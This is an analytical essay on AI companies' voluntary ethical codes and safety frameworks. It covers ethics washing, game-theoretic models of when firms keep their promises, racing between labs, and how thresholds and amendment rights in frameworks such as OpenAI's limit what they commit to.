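# Voluntary ethical codes of AI developers: when they work and when they fail

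## What self-imposed codes are and what their authors want from them

A self-imposed code is a published rule of conduct that an organisation or profession adopts without being legally required to. AI companies have produced many such codes since about 2016. Some are half a page of values, while others are long technical documents about biological weapons and stolen software. A code's author chooses its wording and can usually change it later.

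### Five kinds of document

The simplest kind of code is a set of principles, a short statement of values that usually includes no test of compliance. Microsoft's list names fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Most other lists are similar. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, compared the wording used by 19 AI companies and found that all of them mentioned fairness or the absence of bias, and nearly all mentioned transparency. Some of this agreement is only in the wording. De Laat points out that one company may use "transparency" to mean explaining how a system reached a prediction, while another may mean showing which facts about a person weighed most.

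A usage policy sets out what a developer's customers may and may not do with its models. Amazon adopted a simple rule of this kind in June 2020, when it suspended sales of its face-recognition service to police departments for a year.

In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A threshold is the level of capability that requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces one of OpenAI's thresholds. A model crosses this threshold if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

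Companies also make pledges to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Having a named recipient makes such a pledge more awkward to break, but the recipient gains no legal power to enforce it.

Professional codes bind individuals rather than firms. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) takes medicine as its model. The World Medical Association wrote its Declaration of Geneva in response to the crimes of German and Japanese doctors in the Second World War, and its Declaration of Helsinki governs research on patients. Medical associations around the world have based their own codes on these two. Two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE, jointly wrote a similar code for software engineers. Strümke and her co-authors argue that when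 only a company's guidelines apply, management can replace an engineer who complains that a hiring tool discriminates. If the whole profession shared a binding rule, the replacement would probably refuse too.

AI codes fall roughly into two periods. In 2016 Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practice. A survey cited in AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* found 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines by 2019, 88% of them from after 2016. Companies began publishing their own in earnest in 2018, a year of scandals over Facebook's user data and Google's work for the Pentagon. The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), an essay by the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame, places these controversies between the release of Microsoft's principles in January and Google's in June. From 2023 the focus shifted from bias and privacy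 towards catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Several developers made voluntary pledges to the White House that year, and in September Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first safety framework. METR had counted twelve by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework, so having one is no longer voluntary there, though the company still drafts it.

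### What the authors hope to gain

Nobody has to write a code, so those who do presumably expect something from it. *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020) provides some of the best outside evidence of what they expect. It draws on observation of technology firms and industry events between 2014 and 2019, and on interviews with people who ran, advised or criticised company ethics programmes. Only two people in the final round of interviews led such a programme inside a firm, but they were unusually frank, and later company statements fit much of what they said.

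The motive that critics stress most is pre-emption of regulation, which means adopting voluntary rules to prevent, delay or shape binding ones. Taylor and Dencik noticed that ethics guidelines tend to appear when a firm's reputation is suffering and regulators are considering limits on its business. Facebook's privacy and public policy manager told them that ethics was "becoming an important platform for legal discussions". In a report that de Laat quotes, the German software company SAP recommended a global code of conduct as a "market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation".

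SAP and Anthropic both used a voluntary text to influence legislators, but SAP wanted less law and Anthropic wanted more. In a review of its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says it hoped such policies would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". It credits them with some influence on later rules in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic is judging its own work, but the California statute does require the same type of document.

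A second aim is trust. The larger firms in Taylor and Dencik's fieldwork treated data ethics as a kind of insurance against public panic. There is some evidence that trust helps win business customers. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. A Salesforce manager added that clients in finance and health care had pushed his company towards Anthropic because they thought its model more secure. Another explanation in the same article is that Claude was winning customers largely because it was better at coding and other office work. Both explanations are probably true, and nobody has separated the two effects. The general public is harder to win over. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety-first image reassures corporate buyers, but also cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of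 American adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, a sharp rise on the year before.

Codes also help with hiring. In 2018 Microsoft employees protested against their company's work for the US border authority, and Google employees against a Pentagon project. Palantir, a data-analytics company whose customers include police and immigration authorities, had anticipated such objections and set up an ethics process in 2012. Courtney Bowman, who co-directs its privacy and civil liberties team, told Taylor and Dencik that most of the company's engineers come from left-leaning universities and that the ethics process brings in "candidates who otherwise would be unwilling to engage with us". Bowman also insisted that the process was not lip service. The two claims are compatible, because a process that staff recognised as empty would do little for recruitment.

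Some codes are also meant to influence rivals. Safeguards take money and time, so a firm that adopts them alone may fall behind. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which each company would strengthen its safeguards because the others had. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, but it is uncertain how much Anthropic caused this, because METR had circulated the general idea the same year. In 2018, Microsoft was more pessimistic about competition in face recognition. It warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" and concluded that only law could set a minimum standard for competitors.

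Some developers write codes to constrain their own later decisions. As a company grows, people who took no part in the founding discussions have to decide, with a launch date approaching, whether a safeguard can wait. Anthropic wanted its policy to work as an "internal forcing function" by making certain safeguards a condition of launching a model. The company says this worked. To meet its own standard, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated this level of protection in May 2025. The same reasoning applies to future managers, though companies seldom say so, and those managers will normally have the power to rewrite the code.

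Finally, authors may believe that what they promise is right. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, recalls that she and her brother Dario "both felt this immense responsibility for wanting to make the world better". A recollection offered to a magazine is weaker evidence than a company's willingness to put itself at a disadvantage. Kahn reports that Anthropic's stance on safety and regulation set it against senior officials of the Trump administration. But that stance could also serve the company's interests. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused it of exaggerating dangers to obtain rules that it was best placed to meet.

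Motives can also differ between an employee and the employer. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist and early researcher in algorithmic fairness, told Ochigame that she had long been personally concerned about discriminatory advertising. Her managers at Microsoft encouraged her research because the company was building an advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems", as The Intercept quotes her.

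### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means publishing ethical commitments for their effect on reputation or regulation without changing conduct. Ochigame's version of the charge carries weight because it comes from an insider who spent 14 months in the AI ethics group of the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership on AI. Ochigame writes in The Intercept that a legislature can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban the technology's use. Ochigame argues that industry supports the first two options and opposes the third, and that talk of "ethical AI" keeps the discussion on the options industry likes.

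Ochigame's main example is face recognition. While San Francisco and three other US cities banned the technology in 2019, Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias, notably in Washington state. Ochigame adds that a large firm may even prefer such a law to none, because it can afford compliance staff that smaller competitors cannot.

A dispute within the Partnership on AI gives the argument some documentary support. In 2018 the Partnership's staff prepared a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms to score defendants before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed such tools altogether. The Partnership's statement dealt mainly with minimum requirements for using them, though the final version included many experts' objection to detaining people based on a score alone. Joichi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, complained in a private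 message that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame took part in the dispute and gives a partisan account of it, but Ito kept the lab in the Partnership and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

*Ethical AI guidelines* (2019) covers 83 sets of guidelines collected by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. It classes 21 of them as voluntary commitments, quality seals or something similar, and only three of those mentioned any oversight or quality control. AlgorithmWatch added that the other 18 might have undisclosed arrangements. The count therefore shows how little an outsider could check in 2019.

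De Laat answered the charge two years later by examining what 24 firms with their own AI expertise had done after publishing their principles. Fourteen had taken no visible step to build the principles into their management, and half had produced neither training material nor software for the purpose. But Google, Microsoft and IBM had trained staff on a large scale and released free tools that other developers could use and modify. IBM's fairness toolkit, for instance, offered about ten techniques for reducing bias, some applied to the data before training, some during training and some to the finished model's predictions. De Laat concluded that the accusation of mere ethics washing is misplaced for these three companies.

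De Laat also disputed the claim about law. Ten of the 24 firms had taken a public position on government regulation, and nearly all of them favoured some. SAP argued in 2018 that Europe needed no new AI law, but later joined the deliberations on one. Because companies began asking for rules only months after the many sets of principles appeared, de Laat saw no sign that the principles had delayed regulation.

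The tools are real, so the crudest version of the charge, that nothing at all happened, is false for the largest firms, though roughly true for many of the others. But de Laat relied on what companies published about themselves, and he says he could not determine whether any product became more responsible or any project stopped. His argument about delay is weaker still, because nobody knows how fast legislators would have moved without the principles.

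The two accounts are closer on regulation than they look. Most of these companies requested the middle kind of law in Ochigame's scheme, with obligations in proportion to risk. IBM and Microsoft both spoke against bans. But Google's chief executive supported a temporary ban on face recognition in early 2020, and IBM gave up its own face-recognition business that year. On the whole, though, a company's request for regulation does not refute Ochigame, who had predicted roughly this kind of request.

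### Two ways for a code to fail

Much of the argument over ethics washing confuses two complaints. One is that a code no longer serves its authors, either because it has stopped bringing the customers, recruits, influence or internal discipline they wrote it to get, or because its burdens outweigh those benefits. The other is that a code serves its authors well but fails the public, because it doesn't reduce the harm that worries people.

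Palantir's ethics process helped the company attract engineers, but its critics think it failed the public. When Taylor and Dencik asked whether the ethics team or the outside scholars on its advisory board could veto any of the company's activities, Bowman replied, "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto." Palantir's published commitments cover matters such as privacy and human involvement in decisions, but its critics mostly object to its working for certain police and immigration programmes at all, so keeping every commitment would not resolve their objection.

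Anthropic's scaling policy is an example of a code failing the company that wrote it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, after concluding that its thresholds had not produced agreement about risk and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic was judging what the policy could do for the company and its aims, which leaves open whether the old requirements were right for everyone else. A person can accept its reasons for the change and still think the public was better off with the earlier promise.

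A smaller case shows that the oversight attached to a code can serve the public and still be short-lived. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, appointed an outside committee to scrutinise its health business, which handled British patients' records. The members signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire their own investigators. They publicly questioned whether DeepMind could keep its parent company from using the health data for profit. The committee ended in 2018, the year Google absorbed the business. Taylor and Dencik call it "possibly a victim of its own success", though the reorganisation alone might explain the closure. If their suspicion is right, the committee stopped being useful to DeepMind because it did what outsiders would have wanted.

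Neither failure is easy to measure. Authors have several goals, which can conflict, as when the same stance pleases Anthropic's corporate customers and angers the White House. Whether a code fails the public depends on what it is compared with. A bias test for face recognition is probably better than no code, but compared with a ban it may do harm by making the technology respectable. Hannah Couchman of the British civil rights group Liberty told Taylor and Dencik that her organisation hesitates to discuss how to make some systems safe when it objects to their existence.

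The two failures also call for different remedies. A company that loses by keeping its promise needs a reason to keep it, such as customers who will pay for the safeguard or rivals under the same obligation. If keeping the promise benefits the company but not the public, someone has to change the code's requirements, because stronger reasons to comply would only entrench the wrong rule.

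## When it pays a company to keep its promise

No court enforces a self-imposed code, so the company that wrote it repeatedly decides whether to keep following it. Economists have a fairly simple account of when it will. This account covers whether the code still benefits the company, but doesn't address whether it protects the public.

### Promises without an enforcer

A self-enforcing promise is one its maker keeps because keeping it is worth more than breaking it. The basic rule in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) is that each party stops cooperating if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. No outsider rules on violations or awards damages. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, added that the injured party's only recourse is to end the relationship after discovering the violation.

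Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied this reasoning to product quality. A firm promises high quality that customers cannot verify before they buy, and it can make a quick profit by delivering something cheaper. Klein and Leffler assumed that all customers soon learn of the cheating and never again buy anything from the firm that they would have to take on trust. Even so, the firm cheats under perfect competition, because the price only just covers the cost of producing the promised quality and the firm has no future profit to lose. Customers foresee this and pay only for the quality they can verify. The firm keeps its promise only if the price is far enough above its costs that the future profit it would lose by cheating outweighs the one-time gain.

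An AI developer with a published code is in a similar position. It keeps a promise as long as

**C ≤ q × (R × d/(1 − d) + S)**

Here C is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, such as the profit from releasing a model before its safeguards are ready. The chance that outsiders find out is q. R is the extra profit the company makes each year because customers, recruits and officials rely on the promise. S is any penalty on top of the lost trust. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. An income of R a year that starts next year and never ends is worth R × (d + d² + d³ + …), or R × d/(1 − d), today.

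Suppose being believed is worth $200 million a year to the company, d is 0.9, there is no penalty, and any breach is certain to come out. Then d/(1 − d) is 9 and the right side is $1.8 billion, so the company keeps its promise even if it could gain $1 billion by breaking it. If outsiders have only a 50% chance of noticing a breach, the right side falls to $0.9 billion and the company breaks its promise, even though its customers care about the promise as much as before.

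| Case | Right side | Does a gain of $1 billion tempt the company? |
|---|---|---|
| R = $200 million, d = 0.9, q = 1, S = 0 | $1.8 billion | No |
| Same, but q = 0.5 | $0.9 billion | Yes |
| Same, but q = 0.5 and S = $300 million | $1.05 billion | No |
| Same, but d = 0.8 | $0.8 billion | Yes |
| Same, but R = $80 million | $0.72 billion | Yes |

A fairly modest penalty can make up for weak checking, which is one reason statutory penalties matter. The effect of impatience is less obvious. A small drop in d, from 0.9 to 0.8, more than halves the value of future trust. A company gives little weight to its reputation in ten years' time if it is running out of money, or if its managers think the next two years will decide who leads the industry.

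R is the hardest number to estimate. It is much smaller than a company's revenue, because most customers would buy a good model from a developer with no code at all. Nobody has isolated it even for Anthropic, whose customers have other reasons to buy. Neil Malhotra, writing for Stanford's business school in 2019, mentions evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and care little about corporate responsibility.

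With the goods Klein and Leffler had in mind, cheating harms the customers, so they have a reason to go elsewhere. But if an AI developer skips a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, its customers receive the same model, perhaps a month sooner, and the danger falls mostly on strangers. Customers would leave only if they cared about those strangers, feared a scandal, or took the skipped test as a sign of general carelessness. The market is therefore likely to enforce a promise to keep customers' data confidential better than a promise to prevent a catastrophe.

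Klein and Leffler also note that if customers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and quality declines. An industry pledge without checks has the same weakness. It may appeal most to companies that want the reputation without the duties. Researchers have studied this tendency, called adverse selection, in the chemical industry.

### When the cost arrives

The examples so far set C at $1 billion from the start, but a company usually makes its promise while C is small. A promise to hold back dangerous models costs nothing as long as no model is dangerous. Suppose that breaking the promise would bring in $20 million in each of the first two years and $3 billion in the third, when a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are unfinished. With the other numbers as in the first row of the table, the company keeps its promise for two years, collecting $200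 million in each, and breaks it in the third. This can happen even if nobody lied. For the company to keep its promise in the third year, the promise would have to be worth at least $333 million a year. That is possible, since a growing company has more customers who rely on it, but the value of their trust has to grow about as fast as the gain from breaking the promise.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It arises when a plan that was best when it was made is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), a paper on economic policy, gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them. So they build, and the government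 then builds the dams and levees.

The problem arises even though the government in this example is not short-sighted or badly informed. Kydland and Prescott attribute it to the fact that nothing makes later policymakers consider how people's expectations of their decisions affected earlier choices. An AI company's later managers are in the same position. Engineers may have joined and legislators may have held back because the company promised to pause, but they have already made those choices by the time the managers decide whether to do so.

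If outsiders understood this in advance, they would give the company little credit for its promise, much as the builders ignore the government's announcement. A company can profit from such a promise mainly when outsiders underestimate the cost of keeping it or cannot tell how the company will weigh that cost.

It also follows that a good reason for abandoning a promise doesn't show that the promise worked. Once people live in the flood plain, levees are the best choice, but an earlier law against building there would have helped. Likewise, a company's reasons for dropping a rule may be sound at the time, even though the rule was meant to settle the matter beforehand. Kydland and Prescott's other example is the patent. Once an invention exists, everyone could use it more cheaply if the government didn't protect it, but few people would want governments to decide this case by case, because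 inventors would stop investing. It makes more sense to decide how long patents should last, which governments do by a general rule.

### What a rival changes

The gain from breaking a promise also depends on what competitors do. If a rival releases its model without waiting, a company that waits loses customers as well as time. Suppose two companies have the same safety rule. Each earns $6 billion if both keep it, and a company that keeps it earns $2 billion if only the other breaks it. Breaking the rule brings a company an extra $1 billion if the other keeps it and $2.5 billion if the other breaks it, but either way costs it $1.8 billion in lost trust. A company that breaks the rule alone therefore earns $5.2 billion, and if both break it, each earns $2.7 billion.

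| Profit in $ billion | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | A 6.0, B 6.0 | A 2.0, B 5.2 |
| **A breaks the rule** | A 5.2, B 2.0 | A 2.7, B 2.7 |

If B keeps the rule, A earns 6.0 by keeping it and 5.2 by breaking it, so A keeps it. If B breaks the rule, A earns 2.0 by keeping it and 2.7 by breaking it, so A breaks it. B faces the same payoffs, so each company does better by keeping the rule only if the other keeps it too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, A keeps the rule if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that B will.

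People in the industry more often speak of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the rule whatever the other side does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international system for slowing development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. That statement fits an assurance game at least as well, in which each company would slow down if it could count on the others to do the same.

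Whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how well they can check each other. If the chance of discovery is only one half, the expected loss of trust falls to $0.9 billion. A company that breaks the rule while its rival keeps it then earns $6.1 billion, compared with $5.2 billion if discovery were certain and $6.0 billion if it kept the rule. Each company now does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, so both break it and earn $3.6 billion each instead of $6.0 billion. They can't solve this dilemma by reassuring each other. Telser's solution is a long relationship in which each side has future cooperation to lose. The same mechanism can support a price cartel, so restraint between rivals doesn't prove that the public gains.

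Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyzed a more realistic version. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their models, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed of development. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Let λ measure the disaster risk from racing, α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown to the speed of safety research. If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not stable, because a leader gains from a short pause even against a rival that never slows down. Between these values, both permanent racing and a joint slowdown are possible, as in the assurance game.

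In the middle range, the gain from racing can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. If its rival races, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the firm race, although both firms would earn more if they slowed down together.

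Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide their progress until they deploy a model. A firm can now race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot erase. In the middle range of risk, the firms keep holding back only if the delay between internal progress and disclosure is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten this delay. The firms in their analysis care only about profit. Firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down more readily.

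In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race by pairing participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants with a maximum of 90% chose unsafe moves about as often as those with a maximum of 60%. Participants in general were more likely to choose an unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers added the analyses behind these last two findings after they had found nothing in their planned comparisons. The finding about opponents is firmer than the one about falling behind, which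 was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The participants were also not running AI companies. Still, the results suggest that a warning about danger may slow a race less than evidence that the rival is slowing down.

### Agreements that rivals can enforce

A promise is more likely to be kept if rivals can punish each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two teams, which lasts about 100 rounds and ends with a prize of 10,000 units. In each round a team either takes safety precautions, at a cost of 1 unit, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The teams also share a market worth 4 units per round in proportion to their speed. A team that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Teams tend to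 copy whatever has worked for others, so successful strategies spread through a population of 100.

The best choice depends on the risk of disaster. If careless teams work at speed s, the boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or roughly 33% and 78% when s is 1.5. Below 33%, the teams together earn more by skipping precautions, because finishing sooner makes up for the occasional disaster. Above 78%, careful teams prevail without any help. Between the two boundaries, the teams face a dilemma, because they would earn more if everyone were careful but carelessness spreads anyway.

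One remedy is to punish every team that skips precautions, by slowing its development. Han and colleagues found that when this punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it also suppresses fast development where the risk is low and speed is better for both teams. They proposed an optional agreement instead. Before the race, each team may offer to take precautions, and the agreement takes effect only if both teams offer. A team that declines can go as fast as it likes without punishment, but a team that signs and then skips precautions is punished by either the other team or an outside institution.

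With this option, the strategy that spreads depends on the level of risk. At low risk, teams decline to sign and race. In the lower part of the dilemma range, they sign, take precautions and punish cheats. At higher risk, they take precautions without signing. Teams that sign and punish do well partly because they take precautions only when the other team has also signed, so a team that declines cannot exploit them. The agreement reduces carelessness in the dilemma range without slowing teams down at low risk. Results were similar when an institution punished the cheats instead.

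Whether it pays to keep a promise depends heavily on the penalties for breaking it. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, teams that sign and then cheat can appear in the population. When Han and colleagues halved the institution's penalty, its effect in the dilemma range became weaker. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between AI developers and users who decide how closely to monitor them. In that model too, weak punishment allows unsafe development to persist or even dominate.

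So "voluntary" in the title of Han and colleagues' paper refers only to the decision to sign. A typical AI company's code has no second signatory and no penalty, so the model gives little reason to expect much from it. The model's results also call for caution. A disaster in the model hurts only the careless team, so the claim that speed is best at low risk ignores harm to the public. The model also makes carelessness attractive by giving a large prize for finishing first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, whereas advanced AI may support several products side by side. If second place still pays well, a company has less to gain by breaking its promise.

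Companies that cannot punish each other may want the state to do it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general AI system and a second company that adapts it. In some cases, a legal minimum leaves both companies better off and makes the product safer, because each can rely on the other's effort. Rational developers would then ask for the law. This gives companies a self-interested reason to make requests like Microsoft's in 2018 for a legal minimum for face recognition. But under some weak rules in the model, the general developer cuts its safety effort to the required minimum, which is less than it would have done with no rule.

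### Promising in order to avoid a law

A company may also make a promise to prevent a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares this to the way an established firm sometimes deters a competitor by making it unprofitable to enter a market. In the paper's model, the possible entrants are consumers, who can enter politics to demand regulation. Firms keep them out by restraining themselves enough that a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

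Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth $500 million to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost $300 million. If companies do nothing, the public can gain $200 million by campaigning. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth slightly more than $200 million to the public, the law would add less than $300 million, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile and the companies avoid the law. Pre-emption need not be a fraud, since the public ends up about as well off as it would have been after paying for the campaign, but the public gets only just enough to make campaigning not worthwhile.

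Now suppose that a government hostile to regulation takes office and the cost of obtaining the law rises to $450 million. Voluntary measures worth little more than $50 million are then enough to prevent it. If the cost rises above $500 million, the companies don't need to offer anything. Avoiding a law is part of R in the condition for keeping a promise. If it accounts for $120 million of the $200 million a year and the threat disappears, only $80 million is left, as in the last row of the first table, and a gain of $1 billion is enough to make a company break its promise. The motive also weakens if a law becomes certain, because restraint can no longer prevent it, though companies may still hope to influence its contents.

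Maxwell and his co-authors tested part of this theory on releases of toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases more where membership of conservation groups had risen, which the researchers took as a sign that the threat of regulation had grown. The result fits the theory, but membership is an imperfect measure of that threat, because members might also put pressure on firms as customers or neighbours.

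Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the other half of the theory, that voluntary measures reduce the demand for law. They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. A single AI developer's safety framework therefore probably does little to hold off a law, while a joint pledge like the one in Seoul might do more. The need for wide participation also brings back the problem of rivals, because every company benefits if there is no law, including those that leave the restraint to others.

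The threat of federal law in the United States has been weak. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration has largely resisted binding AI regulation and sees a slowdown as dangerous in itself. Yet Amodei wrote in a 2026 essay that many policymakers were "showing increased openness to taking action", and California already has its law on safety frameworks. A company that expects the threat of federal law to return has a reason to keep its code now, if it is patient enough.

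Pressure from customers and activists can also partly replace the threat of law. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled firms that face both regulators and boycotts. Without a regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and this restraint helps activists and hurts the firms. With a regulator, firms restrain themselves to pre-empt regulation, and activists boycott them to make regulation more likely. Voluntary restraint can therefore outlast the threat of law, but only where somebody is willing to bear the burden of keeping up a boycott. In the published version, Egorov and Harstad add that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay.

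### Conviction, staff and disagreement about risk

Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty itself. Some managers surely do. A manager who dislikes breaking her word knows that she has broken it even if nobody else finds out, so her reluctance, unlike a concern for reputation, does not depend on q. In the example where outsiders have an even chance of noticing, the right side is $0.9 billion, so a reluctance worth another $100 million would be enough for her to resist a gain of $1 billion. But a manager who believes that the world is safer with her company in the lead may see it as her duty to break a rule that threatens that lead.

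Most of these models also treat a company as one decision-maker, although its staff can affect nearly every term in the condition. Employees are likely to learn of a breach before outsiders do, and if they object publicly or resign, they raise both the chance of discovery and the damage from losing trust. In de Bettignies and Robinson's model of corporate responsibility, firms can profit by letting socially responsible employees correct social ills. In some settings, a firm does best by lobbying for bad rules and then benefiting from behaving better than they require, so conscientious staff do not guarantee a better result for society.

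The 2026 petition shows both the strength and the limits of staff pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that its signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so concern about speed reached the top of several companies. But the signatories asked the government to help build tools for slowing down, rather than asking their own employers to slow down alone, roughly as the two-company game would predict.

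The most serious omission in Han and colleagues' model is probably uncertainty about risk. In the model, a single number separates races in which speed is good for both teams from those in which it isn't. Real developers have no such number and can honestly disagree. With a speed of 1.5, a company that puts the risk of disaster at 20% would conclude that both should race, while one that puts it at 60% would conclude that both should be careful. Han and colleagues see this ignorance as an argument for optional agreements, because nobody has to measure the risk before offering one. But a company that underestimates the risk may see no reason to sign.

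## How thresholds, exceptions and amendment rights limit a promise

So far, breaking a promise has meant something obvious, such as releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, but real codes are seldom that clear. Their wording affects whether anyone could show that a company had broken its promise, and so limits q, the chance of discovery. A company that chooses the wording can also write a promise that barely restricts what it does.

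### A principle and a rule

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains both a vague principle and some fairly precise rules. OpenAI writes on the first page, "We build for safety at every step". It is hard to think of conduct that would breach this principle, because if the company skipped a test, it could reply that the test was unnecessary or that it had pursued safety in some other way. Nobody in particular decides whether OpenAI has followed the principle, and deleting it would not change what the company has to do.

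The rule for models that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons is more definite. That help is measured against the tools available in 2021. Once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft as well as misuse before releasing it. OpenAI would plainly breach this rule if, for example, it found that a model had crossed the threshold and released it the next day with no safeguards.

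Less blatant cases depend on judgement. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests suggest that a model has crossed the threshold, but the final finding also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's list of possible safeguards is only illustrative. A release with weak safeguards is therefore a breach only if someone judges them insufficient.

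OpenAI makes that decision internally. A Safety Advisory Group of its staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a delegate, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group, though a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI amends the framework through the same process. It reviews the framework at least once a year but sets no notice period for changes, so it could change a rule shortly before a launch that would have broken it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the laws of California and the European Union. In it, the company promises to publish material changes to that document, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them, so outsiders may get the explanation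 only after a change has taken effect. The promise does not cover the older framework, although OpenAI (2026) calls that framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The rule for OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, sounds stricter. It is a pause commitment, under which OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards" that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it largely controls when the pause ends. In 2025 the company also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the text in August 2026, when a model called Astra might already have reached that level in cybersecurity. The delay broke no promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation.

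### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

OpenAI's wording is better than most by one measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria to compare the texts of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if its commitment was exemplary, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

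Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The criteria fall into four dimensions. The table's last column gives the score a company would get by copying the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
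| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

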